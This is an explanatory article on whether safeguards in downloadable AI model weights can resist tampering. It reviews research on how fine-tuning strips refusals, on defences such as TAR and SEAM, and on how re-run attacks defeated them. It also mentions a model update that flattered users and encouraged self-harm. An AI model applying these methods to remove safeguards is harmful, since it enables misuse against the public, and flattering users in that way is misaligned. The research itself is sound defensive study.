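# Can Safety Be Built into AI Model Weights That Anyone Can Download?

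## What does someone who downloads a model's weights hold?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are open-weight language models. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, meaning the company keeps the weights and users send requests to its servers. Developers of both kinds train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. But a person who has downloaded an open-weight model holds the weights that produce those refusals and can change them. Researchers don't yet know whether a developer can put anything into the weights that survives such changes, and some consider the problem intractable.

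Developers have reasons to publish weights anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People without that money can study a published model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. The report also places the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, so the question of built-in safety applies to strong models as well as weak ones.

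### Weights and the forward pass

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the totals. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. One run from input to scores is called a forward pass.

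Here is a layer small enough to work by hand, with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the first input measures how much a request has to do with chemistry, and the second is 1 if the request looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The outputs are a push towards answering and a push towards declining, and the larger one wins. Four weights connect them:

answering = max(0, 1 × chemistry − 3 × harm)

declining = max(0, 0.5 × chemistry + 2 × harm)

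The "max" is the fixed rule that turns a negative total into zero. A harmless chemistry question has inputs of chemistry 2 and harm 0. Answering scores 2 and declining scores 1, so the model answers. A harmful one has inputs of chemistry 2 and harm 1. Answering scores 2 − 3 = −1, which becomes 0, and declining scores 1 + 2 = 3, so the model declines. Someone who has the file can set the two weights on "harm" to zero. The harmful question then scores 2 for answering and 1 for declining, the same as the harmless one, so the model answers it.

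Real models are far more complicated than this. Code World Model, the subject of Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), has 32 billion weights and is considered relatively small. Few of the numbers inside such a model have a meaning anyone could label. Still, the calculation is mostly multiplication and addition of this sort, and it runs the same way whether a weight came from training or someone typed it in.

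### Where the weights come from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. One round of these adjustments is a training step. Bengio and colleagues describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage and that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

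Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, or reward it for outputs that people prefer. This later stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but does not remove its ability to answer them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset, and it uses the same nudging procedure. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can do it, so the downloader can use the same method that the developer used to teach the model to refuse.

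### What is in the release, and what stays behind

A typical release contains the weights, a description of the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect) and the inference code, which carries out the forward pass. These are enough to compute the model's output for any input. The release usually omits the training code and the training data, which aren't needed to run the model. Because of these omissions, Bengio and colleagues avoid calling most of these models "open source". Llama models, for instance, come with inference code only and under a restrictive licence, which may matter in court but does not change the downloaded file.

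The download also leaves out the system the developer built around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems often include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but as Casper and colleagues observe, whoever runs the model can easily switch them off. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper. In his comparison, some companies control how you deal with the helper, but an open-weight model is one you "take home and do whatever you want with".

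### The user of a hosted model

Someone who uses a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, holds much less. They send text and get text back. The developer can check who they are, watch what they ask for, block a reply or close the account. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the requests went through its own system, whereas no developer would have seen them if the same people had run an open-weight model at home.

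Hosted models have weaknesses too. Users can sometimes word a request so that the model answers when it should decline. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, and Casper and colleagues note that several experiments in undoing safeguards used such services. But the developer keeps the weights and can fix a weakness once it learns of it. Central control can also hinder legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models instead.

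Hosted and downloadable models differ most after a mistake. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual misusers, but people who have copies can keep them and upload them again. The developer can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. So a developer has to judge its safeguards before release, against methods of attack that may not exist yet.

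### Ability and disposition

A model's ability is what it can do when its refusals are absent, and its disposition is what it tends to do when asked. In the toy layer above, the weight of 1 from "chemistry" to "answering" is the ability, and the two weights on "harm" are the disposition to decline. Setting those two weights to zero removed the disposition to decline and left the layer's knowledge of chemistry unchanged.

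Some evidence suggests that real fine-tuning works in a similar way. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top, and more fine-tuning on a relevant task quickly brings the hidden capability back. If that holds for refusal training, a model can decline every dangerous request its developer tries and still contain everything it needs to answer them. This observation is the starting point for the argument that public weights always leave a complete path to the harmful answer.

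In testing, a model's refusal is easy to mistake for inability. Meta ran Code World Model and three other open-weight models on 40 hacking puzzles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11, the most of the four, but none of the hard ones. Meta's testers noticed that it sometimes offered general advice about a puzzle without attempting it, and they suspect that these "soft refusals" partly explain why it solved no hard puzzles. Someone who removed the refusals might get a better score from the same weights. How much better is unknown because Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that someone misusing the model would not be an expert in developing language models.

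### Measuring ability with WMDP-Bio

Researchers testing safeguards need a measure of dangerous ability that is safe to publish. The most common is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a test that Li, Pan and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it, in fields such as virology and the history of bioweapons, but they don't cover how to make a weapon.

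In Li and colleagues' procedure, the evaluator looks only at the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer. Because refusal is not one of the four options, a model that would decline the question in conversation still gets credit for what it has learned, so the test comes closer to measuring the model's ability than its tendency to refuse.

However, the test measures only knowledge, and a weapon-maker needs more than that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may lack the reasoning to put the facts together in the right sequence. They also compared the test with 122 biology questions that their experts had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after training meant to erase the knowledge. This is decent evidence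 that the test tracks more hazardous knowledge, though it comes from only two models and the same multiple-choice format. It doesn't show whether a novice with the model would make any progress in a laboratory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly cautions that differences in score on the chemistry questions do not directly establish differences in operational capability for misuse.

Models were also scoring high on this test by 2024, when Li and colleagues measured 76.3% for Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, and 65.5% for Zephyr-7B, which has 7 billion. Since models of that size and date did this well, a high score is weak evidence that one of today's models would give practical help to an attacker.

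Scores in the middle need careful interpretation for a different reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that excluded any question three other models could answer from the options alone.

A model that scores low on a test may still hold the knowledge being tested, although Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that it probably doesn't. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, started from a version of Llama 3.1 in which earlier training had suppressed knowledge of biology, and which scored 20.4%, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning it for between 20 and 120 steps, depending on the settings, raised the score above 60%. So few steps are unlikely to have taught the model that much biology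 from nothing, and most of it was probably there already. For open weights, then, a score is most informative when someone has tried hard to raise it.

### The adversary and its budget

Whether a safeguard holds depends on who is trying to remove it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume an adversary with unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power. This person can change any number in the file, add or delete layers, and fine-tune the model on any data they can find. Changes to the weights or to the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between layers) are tampering when they are meant to weaken a safeguard.

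The adversary cannot train a comparable model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude anyone who would use a significant fraction of the original pretraining compute, because such a person could train their own model without safeguards. Rosati and colleagues make the same exclusion. The question of building safety into weights only makes sense with this limit, because even withholding the weights would not stop an adversary who could build the model themselves.

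Rosati and colleagues also exclude anyone who can afford to distil the model, that is, to train a second model to imitate its outputs. This exclusion favours the defender more. Bengio and colleagues mention a case where distilling into an already pretrained model reportedly cost about $10,000. A copy made that way might have much of the original's general skill but lack whatever made its weights hard to alter.

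An adversary who is far from able to build a model can still fine-tune one for much longer than a safeguard's designers had in mind. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. O'Brien and colleagues tested an attack of about 10,000 steps, twenty times as many, on 305 million tokens. It took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the 550 billion tokens on which they had pretrained the model.

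The developer and the adversary also both need a working model. A developer could defeat all tampering by overwriting the weights with noise, as Tamirisa and colleagues point out, but would then have nothing worth releasing. An adversary who removes the refusals but wrecks the model's reasoning has gained little. Tamper resistance is therefore the minimum resources that an adversary from a stated class needs to defeat the safeguard while keeping the model useful.

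Setting that class low, as Meta did when it assumed a misuser without expertise, overlooks that altered weights are as easy to share as the originals. Once one skilled person has removed the safeguards, somebody with no skill can download the result. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and CBS News found more than 8,000 listings by searching Hugging Face for a single term.

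## Does the argument that public weights always leave a complete path go through?

Researchers who doubt that developers can build safety into public weights usually rely on an argument that they state in a sentence or two. Written out in full, as a reconstruction, it has four premises:

1. The released files are enough to compute the model's output for any input.
2. A safeguard stored in the weights is part of that computation.
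3. Whoever holds the files can change any part of the computation.
4. Some change that the holder can afford removes the safeguard and keeps the ability behind it.

If all four are true, the release leaves a complete forward path. This path is a computation that turns a harmful request into a useful answer using only the released files, after someone has altered them with little effort.

Casper and colleagues come closest to the argument when they write, "With enough fine-tuning on enough data, safeguards for any model can be undone." They infer that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper likewise said that safeguards built into a model's parameters "can be undone with enough work". Researchers mentored by Jeffrey Ladish made an earlier version of the argument in 2023, after removing the refusals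 of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a leading open-weight model, for less than $200. They concluded in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* that once weights are public, "safety training does not effectively prevent model misuse".

The first three premises are true almost by definition. Premise 1 is part of what makes a model open-weight. Casper and colleagues likewise don't count a release as open-weight in the traditional sense if the developer keeps some of the layers on its own server, because users can't run the full model independently. Premise 2 only specifies which safeguards the argument covers. It excludes separate filters, which the holder can switch off. Premise 3 follows from the files being on the holder's own computer. A developer could include a check that stops the program if the weights have changed, but the holder could delete the check because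 it would be part of the download.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which is a claim about cost. The other three premises show only that the holder can change the released weights to any other values. Some set of values presumably gives competent answers to harmful requests, but the holder needs an affordable way to find it. Without the words "that the holder can afford", premise 4 would be trivially true, because fine-tuning for long enough on enough data amounts to training a new model.

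The word "always" makes the argument harder to defend, because premise 4 would have to hold for every model, safeguard and ability. The evidence covers only particular safeguards that people have removed. Each removal establishes premise 4 for that release, but failed attempts can't quite refute it, since another change within the adversary's budget might work. Refuting it would take a proof that covers every such change. In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues knew of no method that definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. That is a good reason for pessimism, but it doesn't show that no such method could exist.

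### A model with two numbers

A toy model shows what premise 4 depends on. Let

output = c × (1 − g)

where the output is the usefulness of the model's answer to a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The number c is the ability and g is the refusal. Everything else the model can do goes through other numbers, which stay as they are.

If c = 1 and g = 1, the model can produce the answer but refuses, so the output is 1 × 0 = 0. If the holder sets g to 0, the output becomes 1.

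If c = 0, the output is 0 for every value of g, so removing the refusal gains nothing. To get a useful answer, the holder has to train c, which takes data.

Finally, let c = k × w, where the developer publishes w and g but withholds k. Setting g to 0 leaves k × w, which the holder can't compute without k.

| What the developer publishes | Output as released | Output after setting g to 0 | What the holder still needs |
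|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, g = 1 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| c = 0, g = 1 | 0 | 0 | Data from which to learn c |
| w and g = 1, without k | 0 | Unknown without k | k, or data from which to learn c |

As released, all three models output 0, so nobody could tell them apart by asking them harmful questions.

In a real model the refusal isn't a single labelled number, but the holder doesn't have to find it because fine-tuning locates it. Suppose someone fine-tunes the toy on one example whose correct output is 1, and measures the error as ½ × (1 − output)². A training step moves each number against the slope of the error, which is c × (1 − output) for g and −(1 − g) × (1 − output) for c. At c = 1 and g = 1, these slopes are 1 and 0. A step of size 1 therefore lowers g from 1 to 0 and leaves c unchanged, which raises the output to 1 and removes the refusal.

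From c = 0 and g = 1, both slopes are 0, so training changes neither value. But if the holder first sets g to 0 by hand, the slope for c becomes −1, and the next step takes c to 1. Training is this fast partly because the ability in the toy model is one number, which a single example reveals, whereas real abilities involve a great many weights.

Still, the toy points to a real problem with treating absence as protection. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, analyse an equivalent pair of releases. Both output zero and carry no information about the right answer, yet one recovers in a single training step and the other never changes under the same training. They conclude that the absence of information at release can't by itself guarantee slow recovery, which also depends on how the weights respond to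 training and on what the model's remaining features already support. (They also dispute O'Brien and colleagues' evidence that data filtering makes a model resist tampering.) So c = 0 describes what a model can do at release but doesn't determine how quickly someone could teach it the rest.

### How premise 4 can fail

A model gives a useful answer to a harmful request only if its tendency to refuse (g) is low and its ability (c) is high. If c is already high in the released files, the holder only has to lower g without damaging c. Otherwise, the holder has to get the ability from somewhere else. Premise 4 therefore fails if removing the refusal takes nearly as much work as retraining, if the ability is absent, or if the release lacks a part that the ability needs.

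To make the refusal hard to remove, a developer has to tie it to the ability, so that weakening one damages the other. Suppose that in the toy model every change that lowers g lowers c by the same amount. Starting from c = 1 and g = 1, the output rises to 0.25 when both numbers reach 0.5, then falls to 0 as the refusal disappears. The holder would then have to train the ability into the model again. But under premise 3, the holder can change the two numbers separately. A tie that holds under one kind of fine-tuning may not hold under another, and the developer needs one that holds under every kind of change the adversary has the resources to make.

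If the model lacks the ability, the adversary has to obtain data and train the model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be. Training may not be necessary, since a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can sometimes answer questions about it when the request includes a textbook.

OpenAI's widely used gpt-oss models provide some evidence about absence. OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially and, according to Bengio and colleagues, reported that the results did not reach its thresholds for high capability. If those tests were thorough, premise 4 failed for the abilities above the thresholds because c was too low, regardless of what had happened to the refusals. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the doubt already described applies to any failed attempt to raise a model's ability.

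A withheld part could be a secret key, some of the model's layers or something stored inside a device. Strictly, withholding it makes premise 1 false only for the ability that depends on it. A single number would be easy to guess, so a real k would have to be too long or complicated to find by trial. Even then, the adversary can ignore both k and w and learn c from data, as if the developer had left c out of the model. So locking an ability can't keep it from the adversary any better than removing it from the same model would, but a lock lets people whom the developer trusts with k still use the ability.

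A release with c = 0, or without k, is structurally incomplete for that ability, which means nobody can compute the ability from the release without something it lacks, such as training data, a key, parameters or a device.

### Why starting again is the ceiling

An adversary who finds that removing a safeguard takes too many resources can instead train a new model without it. Removal therefore never has to take more resources than training a new model, and calling a safeguard "impossible to remove" can only mean that removing it takes at least as many.

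Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, built this limit into their goal. They proposed "self-destructing" models, which would be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". Their measure of computing cost is a subtraction:

saving = cost of reaching a given score from random weights − cost of reaching it from the released weights

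An ordinary pretrained model saves the adversary a great deal of work compared with starting from random weights, and a perfect defence would eliminate that saving. A developer might conceivably make the released weights a worse starting point than random ones, but this would add no protection because the adversary would use random weights instead. Henderson and colleagues define a similar measure for data, in which an ideal self-destructing model learns the harmful task from a fixed set of examples no better than a randomly initialised model does.

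They tested the version for data on a very small language model, which they trained to stay good at identifying people's professions from short biographies while becoming useless for identifying their gender. Afterwards, an adversary who fine-tuned it to identify gender did about as well as one who started from random weights, at every dataset size they tried. This shows that a defence can reach the ceiling in at least one small case, against the fine-tuning methods they searched over. They didn't test how much computation an adversary would need.

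The experiment also shows that blocking one model from learning a harmful task achieves very little if the task is easy to learn from scratch. With the original biographies, a randomly initialized model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, so a pretrained model had hardly any advantage for a defence to remove. The researchers therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" or "their" to make the task harder.

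For a dangerous ability in a large model, the ceiling may be far above what removal costs now. The Llama 2 researchers judged fine-tuning to be "orders of magnitude cheaper" than creating an AI from scratch. Defences therefore have a lot of room to improve, but even a large improvement may not be enough. A defence that made the researchers' $200 removal a hundred times more expensive would raise the cost to $20,000, which many people and most organisations could pay.

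The practical ceiling is often lower than the cost of pretraining, because an adversary can take any cheaper route to the same ability. One route is distillation, and another, as Henderson and colleagues point out, is to switch to an equally capable open model if one is available. Bengio and colleagues discuss evaluating a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and technologies. By that standard, even a perfect safeguard does little good if a comparable model without it can be downloaded. But they also warn that small additions can compound over successive releases into a large total, even when each one looks acceptable.

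### Irremovable refusal and unreachable ability

Discussions of safe open weights often merge the claim that a developer can make a disposition to refuse impossible to remove with the claim that a developer can make an ability impossible to reach. In the toy model, the first claim is that g can stay at 1 while c is also 1. The second is that no method can raise c × (1 − g) to 1 with little effort.

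An irremovable refusal would make the ability behind it unreachable, but an ability can also be unreachable without one. If a model had never learned virology, it would still give useless answers about viruses after someone stripped out every refusal. The Llama 2 result is therefore strong evidence against irremovable refusal, at least with the training methods of 2023, but it has little bearing on whether a developer can keep an ability out of reach by leaving it out of the model.

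The distinction also affects which harms a developer can address. Writing a threatening letter takes little more than the ability to write. A developer can't remove that ability without ruining the model, so training the model to refuse is the only safeguard the developer can build into the weights. Detailed knowledge of a pathogen is easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Similarly, Casper and colleagues read the existing evidence as suggesting that leaving text about whole scientific fields out of the training data builds more durable safeguards than filtering aimed at toxicity or refusal.

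Published work doesn't always distinguish the two claims. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends research on unlearning, which it describes as a way to "selectively erase high-risk behaviours or knowledge", as though success with one would carry over to the other. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies whether someone can use new data to teach a released model a capability that the developer has ruled out, and it does distinguish this question from preserving refusals. However, it counts data filtering among the defences that mainly preserve refusals, which seems wrong because filtering keeps knowledge out of a model and doesn't teach it to refuse anything.

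### The comparison with copy protection

Sellers of films and games have a similar problem. Someone who buys an encrypted film has to be able to watch it, so the seller must supply a player that can decrypt it. The buyer then has the film, the lock and the key, and the seller can only try to hide the key inside the player. The first three premises also hold here: the disc and player together are enough to produce the picture, the lock is part of how they work, and the buyer can take them apart. As with altered weights, one person who breaks the lock can share an unlocked copy with everyone else.

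However, a film seller has to deliver the thing the lock protects, because the paying customer and the pirate want the same film. In the toy, the seller must ship c = 1 together with a means of setting g to 0. A developer of language models usually does not want to give the public detailed help with a weapon. It can leave that ability out or keep the key to itself, and most users will lose little. Copy protection is therefore a good comparison for a model with a dangerous ability behind a refusal, but a poor one for a structurally incomplete release.

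The comparison also understates what an adversary could do. A model with a good grasp of biology might learn a missing topic from a modest amount of text, whereas nobody can reconstruct a missing film from a general knowledge of cinema. The new ability wouldn't need to match the one the developer left out, as long as it was good enough to use.

Some software sellers rely on secure hardware instead of hiding a key in the program. Casper and colleagues cite this as a precedent for locking a model to particular devices, although they expect this locking to be useful for safety only in niche applications. The protection would come from the device, not from the weights alone.

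### Is a higher cost worth having?

Henderson and colleagues regarded licences, access restrictions and filters as imperfect measures that each make misuse harder. They wanted the weights themselves to serve as "a last line of defense" because models leak or become public anyway. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and said this showed that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". *Beyond the Binary* recommends investing in such methods but calls them "early-stage and technically demanding". Casper said in his talk that progress on these training methods had been very limited, but he was still excited about improving them and thought the available ones could meaningfully reduce the risks.

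The case against mostly concerns who would be deterred. Rosati and colleagues, in their February paper, argue that requiring a substantial training budget stops only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state developing weapons. Casper and colleagues doubt that current resistance does even that. They point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it isn't clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier.

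The ease of sharing altered weights further weakens the case for raising the cost of removing safeguards. A cost of $20,000 would deter most individuals if each had to pay it, but it protects the public only if nobody who can afford it is willing to publish the altered weights.

The case for making safeguards harder to remove is stronger where there is no adversary. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can weaken its refusals by accident, but if a safeguard survives the fine-tuning, a user who isn't trying to remove it won't look for a way round it. Rosati and colleagues call this the safety regime, as opposed to the security regime, in which there are motivated attackers. A defence that would fail against a determined attacker could still be worth having in the safety regime.

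The Llama 2 researchers drew a much harsher conclusion in 2023: "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution". That follows if a removable refusal is all that keeps the public from a dangerous ability, but not if the model lacks the ability and adding it is expensive enough.

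## How well do safeguards trained into the weights hold up?

Developers of open-weight models usually rely on refusal training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection it gives by testing models before and after removing their refusals. They used ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, released in 2024, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. To remove the refusals, they fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. This small set can teach a model to comply without teaching it much biology.

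They define a model's effective dangerous capability as a product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons that it answers instead of refusing. Their product has the same form as c × (1 − g) in the toy model, where accuracy corresponds to ability (c) and compliance to the absence of refusal (1 − g). The safety gap is the product after the safeguards are removed minus the product before.

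Before their refusals were removed, the models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Afterwards they complied with up to 95%, while their accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the Llama model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. If both of these went from 5% compliance to 95%, the product of compliance and accuracy would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the small model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the large one. Removing the refusals gives access to whatever knowledge a model contains, and larger models contain more, so the gap between the products before and after removal widened with size in both model families.

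Tests of the intact models would have missed this, because those models' products stayed below 0.05 at almost every size. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the refusals removed.

The measure is rough. It doesn't check whether the model's answers to the dangerous questions are correct, and a model that guessed at every biology question and refused nothing would still score 0.25. Guessing inflates the scores of small models most, so the real gap probably grows faster with size than the measured gap. Fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse. A judge model rated them 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers, although the loss shrank as models got larger. Another way of altering the models, which involves no training, left the quality of the answers about the same.

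None of this took unusual resources. The researchers had eight high-end chips, enough to fine-tune even the largest model once they had compressed it. Many people outside research have also removed refusals, and thousands of the altered models are on Hugging Face.

Premise 4 clearly holds for ordinary refusal training. But developers never designed that training to survive fine-tuning, and several research groups have since built defences intended to survive it.

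### TAR: training against a simulated adversary

Refusal training improves the model that the developer releases, but an adversary will fine-tune that model before using it. Tamirisa and colleagues designed a defence called TAR ("tampering attack resistance") to keep the model safe after fine-tuning too.

The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard. Where the aim is to restrict dangerous knowledge, this step pushes the model's internal activations on dangerous text towards random values, which lowers its score on WMDP-Bio to near chance. The developer then repeats the following loop, 750 times in the main experiments:

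1. Take a copy of the current model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an adversary would.
2. Measure how the copy behaves on dangerous text.
3. Work out which small change to the copy's weights would make it less useful to the adversary, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, adjust the original weights to preserve performance on harmless text.

The third step uses a shortcut, because tracing exactly how each original weight influenced all 64 steps of the simulated attack would take a great deal of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights, so if a change would make the attacked copy perform worse, they apply the same change to the original.

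In symbols, with θ for all the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average over attacks of T(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

T is low when the attacked model is useless on dangerous text. R is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and its internal activations on that text stay close to what they were before the loop began. The two λs set the weights of T and R, and for biology the researchers gave T four times the weight of R.

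The choice of T mattered a lot. One option is to make the adversary's error as large as possible, as Henderson and colleagues had done with their small model. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell, so an adversary who kept going would have succeeded. They changed T to reward the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. With this version, the simulated adversary eventually made no progress at any point in its 64 steps.

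"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. With four other defences, the average after the attacks was between 61% and 66%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, the TAR model stayed within a few points of chance.

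However, the method lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, the ordinary model complied with 72.5% of a set of harmful requests and the TAR version with 63.9%. The researchers also reported that TAR held up unevenly against fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute.

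### SEAM: making harmful learning destructive

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that defences such as TAR only make harmful fine-tuning harder, because an adversary can still use a model's error on harmful examples to work out how to change its weights. Their defence, SEAM, extends the idea of a self-destructing model. The adversary can still work out those changes, but making them breaks the model.

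It works through gradients. A gradient is the list of the error's slopes, one for each weight. Let h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and b the gradient of its error on ordinary, harmless ones. A step of size η that reduces the harmful error changes the ordinary error by approximately

−η × (h · b)

where h · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with two weights, a step size of 0.01 and h = (3, 4). If b = (4, 3), then h · b = 24, and the ordinary error falls by 0.24. Learning to give harmful answers has made the model slightly better at everything else. If b = (−3, −4), then h · b = −25, and the ordinary error rises by 0.25. Every step towards harmful answers now costs the adversary some of the model's general ability.

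To get a model into this second condition, the developer minimises the sum

U + α × P + β × sim(h, b)

The last term is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is h · b divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. In the example it falls from 0.96 to −1. U is the negative of the model's error on harmful answers, so minimising it pushes the model away from them. An adversary then needs more steps to restore those answers, and each step does more damage. The researchers take the logarithm of this term so that it doesn't ruin the model by itself. P is the model's error on a set of refusals, and keeping it low keeps the model working despite the effects of the other two terms.

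Minimising the similarity between gradients requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of those changes would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Wang and colleagues avoid computing this table by shifting the weights very slightly, recalculating the gradients and using the difference as an estimate. They also prove an upper bound on the estimate's error.

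SEAM was tested mainly on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Before any attack, the model trained with SEAM averaged 50.8% on four general tests, against 51.6% for the original, and it could still learn harmless tasks about as well. After mild fine-tuning on harmful data, it still refused harmful requests. After the most aggressive fine-tuning, its average on the general tests fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. Attackers therefore could not get a model that both complied with harmful requests and still worked.

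The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score passes 10% while its average on the general tests stays above 30%, and by this rule none of the attacks in their main comparison succeeded. In another experiment, they trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven different ones. The mildest of these attacks produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and left general ability at 49.7%, which would narrowly count as a compromise. The undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still helped. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design attacks to gain a harmful skill while preserving the rest of the model, and that they had tried only a few of this kind.

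SEAM is an attempt to create the link needed in the toy model, where lowering g also lowers c. However, it links two gradients, so it constrains an adversary who follows the harmful gradient, and under premise 3 an adversary can change the weights in many other ways.

### Running the same attacks again

Researchers who propose a defence also choose the attacks they test it with. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked how much this matters for the version of TAR meant to restrict knowledge of biology and for RepNoise (Rosati and colleagues, 2024), which pushes a model's internal activations on harmful requests towards random noise. They attacked both defences only with fine-tuning, which each was supposed to withstand.

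Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples, so the same attack can give different results each time. They ran three of the attacks from the TAR paper five times each, using the original team's code. The published results fell within the range they found, but the most successful run of each attack raised the model's WMDP-Bio score above 60%, close to where it had been before TAR. The published RepNoise tests had no randomness because the code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three training speeds they tried.

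They then replaced the TAR team's training code with a standard, widely used version, which made the attacks more reliable. A minor change to the training settings had the same effect. An adversary would lose little by making either change, and would probably start with the standard code anyway.

Researchers raised the first public TAR model's test score without altering the model. On the usual form of the test, it scored about 25%, which is what guessing among four answers would give. It got more than 45% right when they put the same questions in the underlying model's usual chat format and read its whole reply, instead of comparing the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. The TAR team's second version no longer had this problem, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

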